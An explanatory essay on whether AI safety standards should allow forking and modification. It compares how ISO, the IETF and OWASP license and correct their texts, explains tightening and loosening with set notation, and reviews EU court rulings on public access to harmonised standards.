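# Should AI safety standards be open to forking and modification?

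## What it means to fork or modify a safety standard

A safety standard is a published document of requirements or guidance that many parties agree to use, so that the people who build, buy and inspect a product can all work from the same text. Standards cover plugs, lifts and medical devices, and in the last few years they have begun to cover artificial intelligence. Eventually somebody wants to change the text because it contains a mistake, the technology has moved on, or a requirement costs more than it seems to be worth. The organisation that issued the standard can publish a new version, or somebody else can copy the standard, alter the copy and put that into use. The second route is called forking, a term from programming, where a group copies a software project's code and develops the copy separately.

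Open-source software licences allow forking, but several of the best-known standards organisations forbid it for their own texts. Writers on AI safety standards disagree about which practice to follow. Their disagreement is about changing the documents that set rules for AI models, not about forking the models themselves, which people do by copying a model's weights and retraining them.

### The main terms

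The formal definition of a standard is narrower than the everyday one. Electropedia (2013), the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. HZN's *Concepts, terms, definitions*, a glossary from the Croatian Standards Institute, groups standards with technical specifications, codes of practice and regulations as types of "normative document". In AI, people also tend to use the word "standards" for codes and security lists that developers rely on but that never went through a formal consensus process.

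EN 18286:2026 qualifies under either definition. It is a European standard for quality management, the internal procedures that keep an AI provider's work in order. According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), it is the first standard published in support of the EU AI Act, the European Union's law on AI systems. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, jointly issue it and control the official text. EN 18286 is also a harmonised standard, meaning that the European Commission requested it and its reference appears in the EU's Official Journal. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, dates the Official Journal reference to 14 October 2026. A company that follows the standard now gets a presumption of conformity, so authorities treat the company as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise.

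A safety framework is an AI developer's own published rules for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, for example, sets "Critical Capability Levels", levels of ability at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the company adds no protections. The developer writes, updates and applies the rules, and is also the party that has to comply with them.

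A revision is a new official version from the issuing body. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance, maintains a list of the ten most serious security risks in applications that use large language models. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* gives the order in the 2026 revision, from prompt injection (text that tricks a model into following an attacker's instructions) to improper output handling. Companies also revise their frameworks. *Published company policies*, an index kept by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, shows nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023.

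A fork is an altered copy that somebody else develops outside the issuing body's control. People routinely make small forks of the OWASP list. OWASP keeps the text on GitHub, a site for shared software projects, and invites the public to submit changes. An outsider usually does this by copying the project, editing the copy and asking OWASP to adopt the edit. Until OWASP agrees, the edited copy is a fork. Most such copies are short-lived, but the list has an open licence, so an outsider whose edit OWASP rejects may keep publishing the altered version if they credit the original and use the same licence.

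A conformity claim is a statement that a named system or organisation meets a named version of a standard, such as "Our quality management system meets EN 18286:2026." The title and the version both matter. Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, an analysis of the draft, recounts that the EU's AI Office judged ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, not fully aligned with the final AI Act. The Europeans wrote a separate standard, and a company that meets the international one does not automatically meet the European one. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, sometimes make weaker statements. Daws (2026), in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, reports that OpenAI set out how its safety, security and transparency work aligns with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. This comes close to a conformity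 claim, but a company can be aligned with a code without meeting every measure in it.

### Five permissions inside the word "open"

Somebody who calls a standard open could have any of five permissions in mind:

- permission to read the text;
- permission to take part in writing it, for instance by sitting on the committee, voting or sending in proposals;
- permission to copy the text and publish an altered version, which an open licence grants and a verbatim-only licence (copy, but change nothing) withholds;
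- permission to use the standard's name, or a conformity mark, which is a protected name or logo reserved for those who pass an agreed check;
- permission to claim conformity with the standard.

These permissions can be granted separately. Imagine a small nonprofit that issues a standard for testing customer-service chatbots. It could post the text on its website with all rights reserved, which would let people read it and nothing more. It could keep the text confidential but collect proposed tests from outside engineers through a questionnaire, so that the engineers help write a standard they never see. It could let a training company put its logo on course slides. It could run a laboratory that checks chatbots against the confidential text, and a company whose chatbot passed could then truthfully claim conformity with requirements it had never read. Alteration is harder to separate from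 reading, because nobody can alter a text without first getting hold of it. The nonprofit could still sell the standard under an open licence. A buyer could then publish an altered version under another name, with no right to claim conformity with the original, while people who had not paid would have no right to read the original.

In practice, issuing bodies grant the permissions in combinations, and the combination for EN 18286 is unusual. A provider has to pay to read the final text, which an online shop sells as a download (iTeh Standards, *Artificial intelligence*, 2026). The draft was easier to get because the Greek standards organisation put CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025) on a public website. A joint technical committee wrote the standard, with Danish Standards as its secretariat. A company with no seat on that committee can still follow the finished standard and say so, and that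 statement carries legal weight now that the Official Journal lists the standard. However, the company cannot publish its own EN 18286 with one clause rewritten.

So EN 18286 is wide open to conformity claims, open to paying readers, and closed to forks. Complaints about the price of a standard concern reading, and cheaper copies would address them without giving anyone the right to alter the text. Complaints that large companies dominate a committee concern taking part. The argument over forking is about the third permission, altering the text, but it also involves the fourth, because an altered copy does much more damage, or much more good, when it can circulate under the original's name.

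### Tightening and loosening

Many changes to a standard make it neither stricter nor weaker, though people argue as if every change did one or the other. Set notation shows how a change can do neither.

Let P(S) be the set of every possible system that would pass standard S, including those that don't exist yet. We can then compare S with an altered version, S′.

- S′ tightens S if P(S′) is a proper subset of P(S). Every system that passes the new version would have passed the old one, and at least one that passed the old version now fails.
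- S′ loosens S if P(S′) is a proper superset of P(S). Everything that passed before still passes, and at least one further system does too.
- If the two sets are equal, the change makes no difference to who passes. Correcting a spelling mistake is normally like this.
- If neither set contains the other, the change is mixed: some systems newly pass and others newly fail.

Suppose a standard S has three requirements: the developer must test a model's hacking ability before release, an outside evaluator must repeat the test, and the developer must report any serious incident within 15 days. Four systems apply.

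| System | Developer tested it before release | Outside evaluator repeated the test | Days the developer takes to report an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | 3 |
| B | yes | yes | 10 |
| C | yes | no | 3 |
| D | no | no | 3 |

Only A and B meet all three requirements, so among these four P(S) = {A, B}. If a new version cuts the reporting deadline from 15 days to 5, B fails and the set shrinks to {A}, so the change is a tightening. If the new version instead keeps the 15-day deadline but drops the outside evaluator requirement, C qualifies and the set grows to {A, B, C}, so the change is a loosening.

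Making both changes at once turns the set into {A, C}. C has replaced B, but two systems still pass, so someone who only counted passes would report no change. It would be accurate for an advocate to call the new version a much stricter deadline and for an opponent to call it the end of outside testing.

The same example shows why P(S) has to cover possible systems as well as existing ones. If the deadline drops from 15 days to 12, A and B are still the only systems that pass. But the change tightens the standard, because a system whose developer needed 13 days would have passed the old version and would fail the new one.

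A system has to meet every requirement, so P(S) is the overlap of the sets of systems that meet each one. Adding a requirement can therefore only shrink P(S) or leave it unchanged, and deleting one can only enlarge it or leave it unchanged. Rewriting a requirement can have any of these effects, or it can admit some systems while excluding others. A series of revisions can also have a mixed effect, even if each revision only tightens or only loosens the standard. If one revision shortens the deadline and the next drops the outside evaluator, the final text is stricter than the original in one respect and looser in another. After many revisions, it may not be possible to say whether the latest version is stricter than the first.

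A tighter standard is not always safer. If the outside evaluator's test were so badly designed that it failed safe systems at random, dropping it would loosen the standard but also correct a mistake. The notation also assumes that a system definitely passes or fails, which is often doubtful for safety frameworks. OpenAI's framework, for instance, requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before the company deploys a model with a high level of dangerous capability. Two careful assessors could disagree about which models meet that requirement, and so about whether a later edit tightened the standard. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of twelve developers' frameworks, found commitments so vague that it is hard to determine whether a company has kept them.

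### Frontier AI in late 2026

Formal standards for the most capable models are mostly still to come, and developers work from rules they wrote themselves. This began in 2023, when the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* acknowledged that nobody had yet established best practices for safe frontier development. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), sixteen companies promised at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 to publish frameworks, four more joined later, and twelve had published theirs by December 2025. The twelve frameworks share some features but differ a good deal. Nine define capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability that call for new protections, and eight include conditions for halting development. All twelve provide for their own updating, so each company can revise its own rules. Their quality is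 uneven. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* calculated that a company adopting every leading practice its peers already use would score 54%, three times the median.

Governments have mostly built on this arrangement. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. In *Trust but Verify*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi et al. (2026) explain that the law lets companies design their own practices because they hold much of the relevant expertise, and gives public bodies the means to check their claims. It has since inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. The federal government is keeping to self-regulation, and in September 2026 six companies signed a joint commitment to independent audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach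 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The newest voluntary text, from December, is a set of ten principles drafted by the Ditchley Foundation, a British nonprofit, and signed by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*).

The network of government institutes that test advanced models is the most likely source of something more formal. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) examined how such institutes could contribute to the work of standards bodies like ISO. In July 2026, an international network of these institutes finished its first guidance document on best practice, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

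On 12 October the British member, the AI Security Institute, went further on its own with *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). Its staff argue that AI progress has outpaced several of the practices developers use to manage risk and oversee their systems, particularly because risks now appear earlier, while a model is still in development. The institute sets out the technical practices and controls it considers most urgent and offers to work with developers on best practice that "could later inform formal technical standards". It says it is not seeking to mandate requirements, and it could hardly do so now. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it has no legal power even to make companies share their models and depends on their goodwill. Frontier AI therefore has many texts that might inform a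 future standard, but no settled rule about who may modify that standard.

### The two opposed claims

The case for restricting modification is that a standard is useful only while everybody means the same thing by it. If only one text is in circulation, a regulator or a customer can act on the claim "this system meets S" without further enquiry. Once altered copies circulate too, they have to find out which version the claim refers to. A company that cannot satisfy the requirement for outside testing could delete it from its own copy, keep most of the title and announce that it complies. Even well-meant forks are a problem on this view, because nobody can properly compare the results of companies that tested against different texts. A consensus standard is also a bargain, in which one party accepted a strict clause in return for a mild one elsewhere, and an outsider who rewrites a single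 clause undoes a deal that took the committee years to reach. In EU law, the presumption of conformity applies to the text cited in the Official Journal, so an altered copy could mislead companies into thinking that they have legal cover when they have none.

The opposing argument is that standards contain mistakes, and that if altered copies are banned, every correction has to wait for the issuing body. An engineer who finds that a required test is useless can write to the committee, but companies that follow the standard will keep running the test until the committee acts. EN 18286 took a year to get from its October 2025 draft to its listing in the Official Journal, which is a long time in AI. Advocates of open modification can cite *Guardrails for growth* (2026), in which the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded that frontier models are advancing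 faster than the ability to manage their risks. They can also cite Ziosi et al., writing for Carnegie, who warn that governments which act too early risk entrenching policies that do not work. If outsiders may fork the standard, the engineer can publish a corrected copy the same week. Other companies can try it, and the issuing body can watch how it performs before deciding whether to adopt the correction. People who need the corrected text can use it even if the issuing body rejects it.

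## How ISO, the IETF and OWASP control and correct their texts

Both sides of the argument about forking can point to organisations that already work the way they recommend. ISO sells its standards and reserves changes to itself and its members. The IETF gives its standards away but doesn't let outsiders publish altered versions. OWASP gives its texts away and lets outsiders alter them. All three correct their mistakes, and how they handle a correction from an engineer depends as much on their procedures as on their licences.

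### ISO and its ballots

ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, is a federation of national standards bodies, one per country, such as BSI for the United Kingdom, DIN for Germany and ANSI for the United States. Companies cannot join, but their engineers can take part if their national body appoints them as experts. A few outside organisations have a liaison, which lets them send experts and comments but not vote. ISO publishes its AI standards jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), so their names begin with ISO/IEC.

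The two organisations share a rulebook, the ISO/IEC Directives, under which a new standard normally goes through these stages:

1. Somebody, usually a national body, proposes the work. Two-thirds of the committee's voting members have to agree, and several countries have to promise experts.
2. A small group of experts writes a working draft.
3. The committee's national members comment on a committee draft, and the experts rewrite it until there is consensus. Committees sometimes skip this stage.
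4. All of ISO's national members can vote on a Draft International Standard, over twelve weeks.
5. They vote again, over eight weeks, on a final draft. ISO leaves this ballot out if the previous one passed and the text needs no technical changes.
6. ISO publishes the standard.

A draft must meet two thresholds in each of the two late ballots. At least two-thirds of the votes from the committee's participating members must be in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast may be against. Suppose 30 participating members vote 21 to 9 for a draft, and ten other ISO members vote 7 to 3 for it. The draft has 70 per cent support in both groups, but it fails because 12 of the 40 votes, or 30 per cent, are against. ISO doesn't count abstentions or negative votes submitted without technical reasons.

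ISO's procedure for correcting a published standard depends on the problem. The simplest procedure covers mistakes introduced during drafting or publishing that could lead someone to apply the standard wrongly or unsafely. Whoever notices the mistake tells the committee's secretariat, often through a national body. If the secretariat and the committee's chair agree, ISO can issue a corrigendum (a short notice of the correction) or a corrected version of the text without a full ballot of its members. For example, ISO/IEC 27001, the standard for managing information security, needed a corrigendum in 2014 because the 2013 edition required organisations to list the assets associated with their information but not the information itself.

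A committee cannot use a corrigendum to change a requirement because it has since learned better. The Directives also rule out using one to update information that has merely gone out of date. Changing a requirement that the members agreed on takes an amendment, which goes back through the committee and the ballots and is published as a separate document to read alongside the standard. ISO allows two such add-on documents per edition, and a third triggers a new edition. At least every five years, the national members also vote on whether to confirm, revise or withdraw each standard.

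An outsider can start any of these procedures by persuading a national body. ISO holds the copyright, and ISO and its members sell copies. Buyers may read and follow the standard, but may not share copies or publish an altered version, even while a procedure is under way. This is stricter than a verbatim-only licence, which would let them share copies.

### National adoption under ISO/IEC Guide 21

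ISO does let one group publish altered versions, namely its own members. A national body can adopt an international standard as a national one, with changes if it thinks its country needs them. ISO/IEC Guide 21 sets out how the national body has to label the result:

- **Identical (IDT).** The technical content and structure are the same. The national body may translate the text and make small editorial changes, such as replacing decimal commas with decimal points. Whatever complies with one text complies with the other, so in the notation used earlier P(S) = P(S′).
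- **Modified (MOD).** The national text departs from the international one on technical points, and the national body identifies and explains each departure. It also keeps the structure close enough for readers to compare the two.
- **Not equivalent (NEQ).** The texts differ and the national body has not clearly identified the differences. Guide 21 does not count this as adopting the standard at all.

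BSI sells the international standard for managing AI as BS ISO/IEC 42001:2023, an identical adoption. The American version of IEC 60601-1, the basic safety standard for medical electrical equipment, is a well-known modified adoption. Its title includes the note "IEC 60601-1:2005, MOD", and the text marks where it departs from the international version to fit American practice. A manufacturer that has tested a heart monitor against the international text can see from the title that the American version requires more work, and can look up what that work is.

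A modified adoption is a fork that ISO and IEC permit and that is labelled as modified. Guide 21 uses "modified" both for national texts that require less than the original and for those that require more, so a buyer has to read the list of deviations to learn whether the changes tighten the standard, loosen it or do both.

This is hardly open modification, because only the national body can do it, and that body already has a vote on the original and normally has to find consensus at home before it publishes. An engineer with a better test for chatbots gains nothing directly. But ISO and IEC do have a procedure for producing altered copies, which suggests that standards bodies don't regard every such copy as a threat. They insist that readers be able to tell which text they have and where it differs from the original.

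Even national standards bodies cannot adopt a modified version of EN 18286, the European standard on AI quality management. CEN and CENELEC require their members to adopt European standards unchanged and to withdraw national standards that conflict with them.

### The IETF and its fixed documents

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes the standards that computers use to exchange data over the internet. Anyone can join a working group's mailing list, read the messages and argue. The IETF has no national delegations and no membership to apply for.

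An IETF proposal starts as an Internet-Draft, a temporary document in a public directory. A draft drops out of the directory if it goes six months without a change or a recommendation to publish, according to *The Internet Standards Process* (Salz and Bradner, 2026), a rewrite of the IETF's procedural rules. A working group that takes up a draft revises it in public until the chairs judge that there is rough consensus, meaning that the group has dealt with the serious objections even if some people still disagree. Anyone may then comment during a period called last call, after which the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), made up of the IETF's area directors and its chair, decides whether to approve the text. Salz and Bradner's rewrite is going through the same procedure and had reached its working group's last call by July 2026, according to the IETF's *Process Document Consolidation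 (procon)*.

Forks are ordinary inside the IETF's process. Participants who dislike a draft can copy it, change it and submit the result as a rival, because the IETF's licence lets them alter each other's texts for IETF work unless a notice in the text forbids it. A working group cannot adopt a draft that carries such a notice. Bradner and Contreras (2008) explain in *Rights Contributors Provide to the IETF Trust*, the IETF's rules on contributions, that the IETF must be able to revise its documents as it learns from experience and as the internet changes. The rules make exceptions for republished standards from other organisations and for descriptions of a company's own technology. Companies often don't want the IETF to revise such a description and present its version as the new one, and standards bodies have much the same fear about forks.

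An approved text becomes an RFC ("Request for Comments") with a permanent number, and each new version of a specification is a new RFC with its own number. The IETF tells participants in its guide *Intellectual property rights (IPR)* that RFCs "never change after they are published", but *RFC Formats and Versions* (Hoffman and Flanagan) relaxed this policy slightly in January 2025. The centre that produces RFCs may now reissue one, for example to repair an error in the underlying file, if the meaning stays the same. It must archive the old version and keep a public record of its reasons. The IETF repeated the rule in RFC 9920, its February 2026 description of how the series works. A correction that changes what an engineer has to build still cannot go into the published text.

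A correction to an RFC can go on a separate list of errata. Russo and Mahoney (2026), in *Current Process for Handling RFC Errata Reports*, trace the list back to 2000, when the editors wanted to stop readers from repeatedly reporting the same typos. Anyone who finds an error fills in a web form with the original wording, the corrected wording and an explanation. The report goes online immediately with the status "Reported", and the system emails it to the authors and the people responsible for that RFC. Staff at the production centre settle the editorial reports. About half of all reports concern technical content, and the area directors decide those for RFCs that came through the IETF's own process. They can mark a report Verified, Rejected, or Held for Document Update, which leaves the point for whoever writes the next version.

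Verified errata appear next to the relevant passage in a separate web version of the RFC. The original doesn't change, so a reader who downloads only the plain text will miss them. The public errata list also includes suspected errors that nobody has ruled on yet. ISO has no equivalent public list of unconfirmed reports, and a fork would be one of the few other ways to warn people that early.

The IESG (2021) accepts errata only for errors that existed when the RFC was published. For example, if an RFC tells a device to wait 30 seconds before reconnecting but the working group had agreed on 3, an erratum can correct the number. If the group did agree on 3 seconds and engineers later discover that this overloads the network, the IESG should reject the erratum because it would change what the community approved, and the engineers need a new RFC. Russo and Mahoney acknowledge that the distinction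 is sometimes hard to make, and that people may be tempted to use errata to repair a bad design.

ISO and the IETF can therefore quickly fix a text that fails to express what its writers meant, but they have no quick way to change a requirement that was written as intended and turned out to be wrong. AI safety standards will probably need the second kind of correction more often, since tests usually turn out to be useless because of new evidence about models, and seldom because of drafting errors.

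### Why the IETF Trust says it cannot permit altered RFCs

Outside the IETF's own process, anyone may copy or translate a whole RFC without asking, and may quote unaltered passages within some limits. They may not otherwise change the text, including the sentences that state the requirements. The main exception is code, which RFCs often contain and which people may change and use in any product under an open licence.

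The IETF Trust, a separate legal entity, holds the rights and grants the licences. It states in its FAQ that it does not generally let people publish altered RFCs, and that it has no right to allow this under the current rules. This is because authors, or their employers, keep the copyright in contributions to the IETF and license them to the Trust, which can pass on only the permissions it received.

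The explanation that the Trust lacks the right to alter text outside the standards process is correct for text from before 10 November 2008, including old passages reused in newer RFCs with a warning attached. Further down the same page, however, the Trust says that contributors since that date have had to grant it this right, though it "may rarely exercise it". Bradner and Contreras's rules likewise let the Trust alter contributions, and license others to do so, unless the contributor has included a notice that forbids it.

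For newer text, the obstacle is a decision by the IETF's participants. *Advice to the Trustees of the IETF Trust* (Halpern, 2020), which records what the IETF wants its Trust to license, reports no consensus for letting people use RFC text where they would need to modify it. According to the Trust, part of the historical reason is that the IETF wanted to keep control of changes to its specifications unless it chose to hand them to another standards body. If the participants changed their minds, the Trust could open much of the newer text fairly easily. For the older RFCs, it would have to go back to the rights holders, and Russo and Mahoney mention that the email addresses on file for those RFCs' authors are often out of date.

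There are narrower ways to get permission to alter an RFC. Authors can alter their own words and let others do so. Anyone else can ask the copyright holder or apply to the Trust, which decides case by case. The IETF Trust (2025) reported in November 2025 that it had received no licensing inquiries and granted no special RFC licences since the IETF's previous meeting. Perhaps few people want to fork an RFC, or those who do expect a refusal. People can alter independent submissions, which are RFCs published without going through the IETF's standards process, without asking unless the author has added a notice against it.

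*RFC Derivative Works* (Thomson, 2024) tried to change the general rule by proposing that the IETF ask the Trust to permit altered versions. A later draft, *Clarification of Derivative Works Restrictions* (Sayre and Carpenter, 2026), is much narrower and deals with the notices contributors use to forbid changes to their text. Some participants have attached these notices to emails. Under the IETF's rules, an email to a working group counts as a contribution, just as a draft standard does, and replying to an email is awkward if nobody may alter or build on it. Sayre and Carpenter presented the problem at an IETF meeting in July 2026 under the title *IETF correspondence must allow derivative works*, using "correspondence" to include minutes, appeals and recordings as well as emails.

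The August version of the draft would confine the notices to Internet-Drafts and RFCs, though a company could still put one on a description of its own technology. The draft would give nobody outside the IETF new permission to publish an altered RFC, because it covers what contributors may withhold from the Trust, not what the Trust grants to everyone else. It is an individual proposal that no working group has adopted, and it lapses on 14 February 2027 unless renewed.

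A larger change may come from the IETF's legal reorganisation. *Update to Recognize the IETF IPMC as the IETF Trust Successor* (Deen, 2026), a draft from 30 November, would name the IETF Intellectual Property Management Corporation as the Trust's successor in the IETF's documents. Participants are also drafting replacements for the contribution rules and the public licence. The current licence is still version 5.0, according to the IETF Trust's *Trust Legal Provisions (TLP)*. Supporters of allowing altered RFCs could use the redrafting to raise the matter again, but they would still need the consensus they lacked in 2020.

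### OWASP and its two AI texts

Besides its list of the ten most serious risks, OWASP publishes two longer texts on AI security, under different licences. The AI Exchange is a guide of more than 300 pages to the threats to AI systems and the protections, or controls, that developers can use against them. The AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS) is a checklist of requirements, at three levels of strictness, that developers and auditors can use to check an application.

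Volunteers write both on GitHub. Every page of the AI Exchange has an edit link. OWASP's *AI Security Overview*, the guide's opening page, describes a group of more than 170 screened authors and invites others to send suggestions. The editors decide what goes in, without a ballot. The lead editor is Rob van der Veer, who founded the project in 2022. If a reader reports a mistake and the editors agree, the editors change the page.

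This process is much shorter than ISO's or the IETF's, and it treats wording fixes and changes to the advice the same way. The editors can act on new evidence as easily as they can fix a typo, but there is no fixed text for an erratum to refer to. A developer who followed a page in March may find that it recommends something else in June, and would need a saved copy, such as the project's PDF snapshot, to show what the earlier advice was.

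OWASP's descriptions of the guide's status don't quite agree. The *AI Exchange Charter* gives the project's aim as "NOT to set a standard, but to drive standards", while the opening page describes the guide as, informally, the standard in AI security. In practice the guide serves as reference material, and the AISVS lists the requirements to pass or fail.

The AI Exchange uses CC0, a legal tool from the nonprofit Creative Commons with which authors give up their copyright as far as the law allows. Anyone can copy, alter and sell the text without giving credit. The AISVS uses a Creative Commons licence, CC BY-SA. As with the top-ten list, anyone who shares the text must give credit and must release altered copies under the same licence, a condition known as share-alike.

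A consultancy could delete half the controls from the AI Exchange, put its own copyright notice on the rest and sell the result without telling clients where it came from. It could also sell a shortened AISVS, but the licence would require it to name the source and let clients copy the shortened version and give it away. These conditions apply only to copies that leave the organisation, so a bank that rewrites the AISVS for its own staff need not publish its version. Neither licence gives permission to use OWASP's name or logo as a trademark, and OWASP does not certify products.

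### From open text to closed standards

The AI Exchange has influenced formal standards more than its legal status would suggest. By OWASP's count, the project contributed 70 pages each, through official liaisons, to ISO/IEC 27090 (the international guidance on security threats to AI systems) and prEN 18282 (the draft European standard on AI security). In a February 2025 email to OWASP's board, *OWASP's role in standardization*, van der Veer (2025) reported that the contributions had succeeded and that the European text had gone out for consultation on 7 February.

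The 70 pages are what OWASP handed over. Committees edit what they receive, so the figure doesn't show how much of the wording survived. The two contributions may well overlap, too. It is still a lot for a volunteer project to supply, and van der Veer's work on all of these texts may be part of the reason. He takes part in writing ISO/IEC 27090, and the EU's member states elected him co-editor in the European work.

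CC0 lets ISO or CEN-CENELEC take a passage from the AI Exchange, edit it and sell the finished standard under its own copyright, without asking permission or sending improvements back. Suppose the AI Exchange advises developers to check their training data for poisoning, meaning examples an attacker has planted to make the model misbehave. A committee copies the passage and adds two sentences to cover data bought from suppliers, which the original overlooked. People who buy the standard get the better passage, but the AI Exchange's editors cannot copy the new sentences, because the standard's copyright covers them. Copyright doesn't protect ideas, so the editors may make the same point in their own words if they know about it.

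The AI Exchange has a project called "EU AI Act Flow Back", led by van der Veer, that brings in the research the group did for its contributions to the European standard. The group can freely reuse its own work but not the committee's finished wording, so the open text can easily fall behind the closed one that the group helped to write.

A share-alike licence would have made it difficult even to move text from the AI Exchange to ISO. If the AI Exchange used CC BY-SA, an edited passage in ISO/IEC 27090 would have to carry the same licence, and buyers could then copy it and give it away, which ISO's sales terms forbid. ISO could cite the guide, or reprint part of it unaltered in a clearly marked section under the open licence. To edit the text and sell it in the usual way, ISO would need separate permission from the copyright holders. In a volunteer project, those may include everyone whose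 sentences are still in the text, unless they have signed over their rights. The IETF Trust has the same problem with its older RFCs.

A formal committee that wanted to build the AISVS requirements into an ISO standard would have to negotiate for them, because the AISVS has a share-alike license. If a company publishes a corrected AISVS, it must release the correction on the same terms, which lets the OWASP volunteers copy it into the original. The AI Exchange is under CC0, so a company that corrects it can keep the correction for its paying customers.

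The choice between CC0 and share-alike depends on where the issuing body expects good corrections to come from. CC0 suits a project that mainly wants committees to adopt its work, as the AI Exchange's charter describes, while share-alike suits one that expects outsiders to improve the text and wants to be able to use their improvements. Share-alike has a drawback for AI safety in particular, because the committees that write the standards with legal effect in Europe cannot easily accept its terms.

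### The five permissions compared

| Permission | ISO | IETF | OWASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the text | Usually by buying a copy | Free to everyone | Free to everyone |
| Take part in writing it | Experts whom a national body or liaison organisation appoints; only national bodies vote | Anyone; the IESG approves the result | Anyone can propose a change; the project's editors decide, and the AI Exchange screens its authors |
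| Copy it and publish an altered version | No, except that national members may adopt a standard with changes and label it under Guide 21 | Copying and translating, yes; altering, only the code, unless the author or the Trust agrees or the RFC is an independent submission | Yes; the AI Exchange sets no conditions, and the AISVS requires credit and the same licence |
| Use the name or a mark | People may name the standard they follow but may not use ISO's logo | People may use the name factually, but not to suggest that the IETF endorses a product | The open licences do not cover OWASP's name or logo as trademarks |
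| Claim conformity | Anyone whose system or organisation meets the standard; independent certifiers check some claims, and ISO itself certifies nobody | Anyone whose product follows the RFC; the IETF runs no certification scheme | Anyone whose application meets the AISVS; OWASP certifies nobody |

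## The right to read a standard that has legal effect

ISO, CEN and CENELEC charge for their standards, and until 2024 anyone who wanted to check what a standard required generally had to buy it. The EU's Court of Justice has since given the public a right to read standards that have legal effect, but not to alter them. The public has gained much less influence over how committees write those standards.

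### How harmonised standards became part of the law

Two nonprofits brought the case that changed this. Public.Resource.Org is an American group that puts laws and technical codes online, and Right to Know is an Irish transparency group. In 2018 they asked the European Commission for four harmonised standards, three on toys and one on nickel released by coated metal objects. Under Regulation 1049/2001, anyone may ask an EU institution for a document it holds, but the institution must refuse if disclosure would harm someone's commercial interests, including intellectual property, unless an overriding public interest favours disclosure. The Commission refused, and in 2021 the General Court, which hears such cases first, upheld the refusal.

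The Court of Justice reversed this on 5 March 2024, in case C-588/21 P. It relied on its 2016 ruling in *James Elliott Construction* that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law although a private organisation writes it. The Commission requests the standard, has to monitor the drafting in detail, checks the result against the legislation and publishes the reference in the Official Journal. Companies that follow the standard are then presumed to comply with the legislation. They may prove compliance in other ways, but the Court accepted that this can be difficult or even impossible in practice.

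The Court then turned to the rule of law, which the Treaty on European Union lists among the EU's values. It reasoned that people need free access to EU law so that they can learn their own rights and duties and check whether others are meeting theirs. Giving copies only to manufacturers isn't enough for that, because a parent who suspects that a chemistry set is dangerous also needs to know what tests it had to pass. The Court concluded that the public's interest in access outweighed the standards bodies' interest in sales, and it annulled the refusal.

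The European Commission accepts that it must disclose a harmonised standard once the Official Journal lists it, but not before. The Journal listed EN 18286 in October 2026, so by the Commission's reasoning anyone can now ask it for the text that online shops sell.

Requesting access can take a long time. Lawyers applied for a list of standards on 31 May 2024, had to ask the Commission to reconsider that November, and got its answer, *Your confirmatory application for access to documents under Regulation (EC) No 1049/2001* (European Commission, 2025), the following May. The four standards in the court case are quicker to see. According to IBF Solutions, a product-safety consultancy, the national standards bodies set up websites where people can view them free of charge, but those sites covered only these four.

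### What the ruling left to copyright law

Advocate General Laila Medina had advised the Court that harmonised standards should have no copyright protection at all. The Court ordered disclosure on narrower grounds and did not decide whether copyright applies. In a joint statement, Danish Standards' *Copyright protection of harmonized standards not in question*, CEN and CENELEC welcomed this and stressed that copyright may still limit what people do with a document they have obtained. Regulation 1049/2001 does preserve such limits, so receiving a standard from the Commission does not give a person permission to put it on a website, let alone publish an altered version.

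National law could still change that. *Harmonized technical standards under EU copyright* (2024), a post on the intellectual property blog The IPKat, reports Medina's finding that every EU country except Ireland excludes laws and official texts from copyright. No EU-wide rule does so, and lawyers dispute whether a harmonised standard is an official text. If a national court decided that it was, people in that country could probably copy the standard and perhaps alter it. Germany's Copyright Act largely rules this out, because it preserves copyright in private standards when a law refers to them without reproducing their wording.

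### The cigarette test

In April 2026 the Court extended the right to read to some ISO standards, in a case brought by a Dutch foundation that campaigns against youth smoking. An EU directive limits the tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide that cigarettes may emit, and refers to ISO standards for measuring them. The foundation thought the ISO method was wrong and argued that cigarettes on sale exceeded the limits. A smoker's fingers and lips block part of the filter, and the method doesn't take enough account of this, so the measured emissions can be lower than what a smoker inhales. Rotterdam District Court agreed that the method was inconsistent with the directive, and the Dutch authorities and several tobacco companies appealed.

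The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the case, C-155/24, on 21 April. According to its press release, *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* (2026), people must have access to these ISO standards that is "general, effective, without charge and non-discriminatory", and the EU must bear the cost, particularly where intellectual property rights protect the standards. But because the foundation had already seen the official text, it could not rely on a different measuring method to get cigarettes withdrawn from the market, even though the standards had never appeared in the Official Journal.

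The Court was deciding whether the ISO method bound a party that had read it, so it did not endorse the method as science. The foundation had found what it considered a serious mistake in the method, and the Court gave it better access to the text but still held it to the text as written.

CEN and CENELEC also welcomed this judgment, saying that the Court had again not ruled on whether copyright exists and had left its protection untouched. The Court did leave that question open, but this does not confirm that copyright exists. The Court's comments on cost do suggest, however, that it thinks free access and intellectual property can coexist.

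### ISO and the IEC against the Commission

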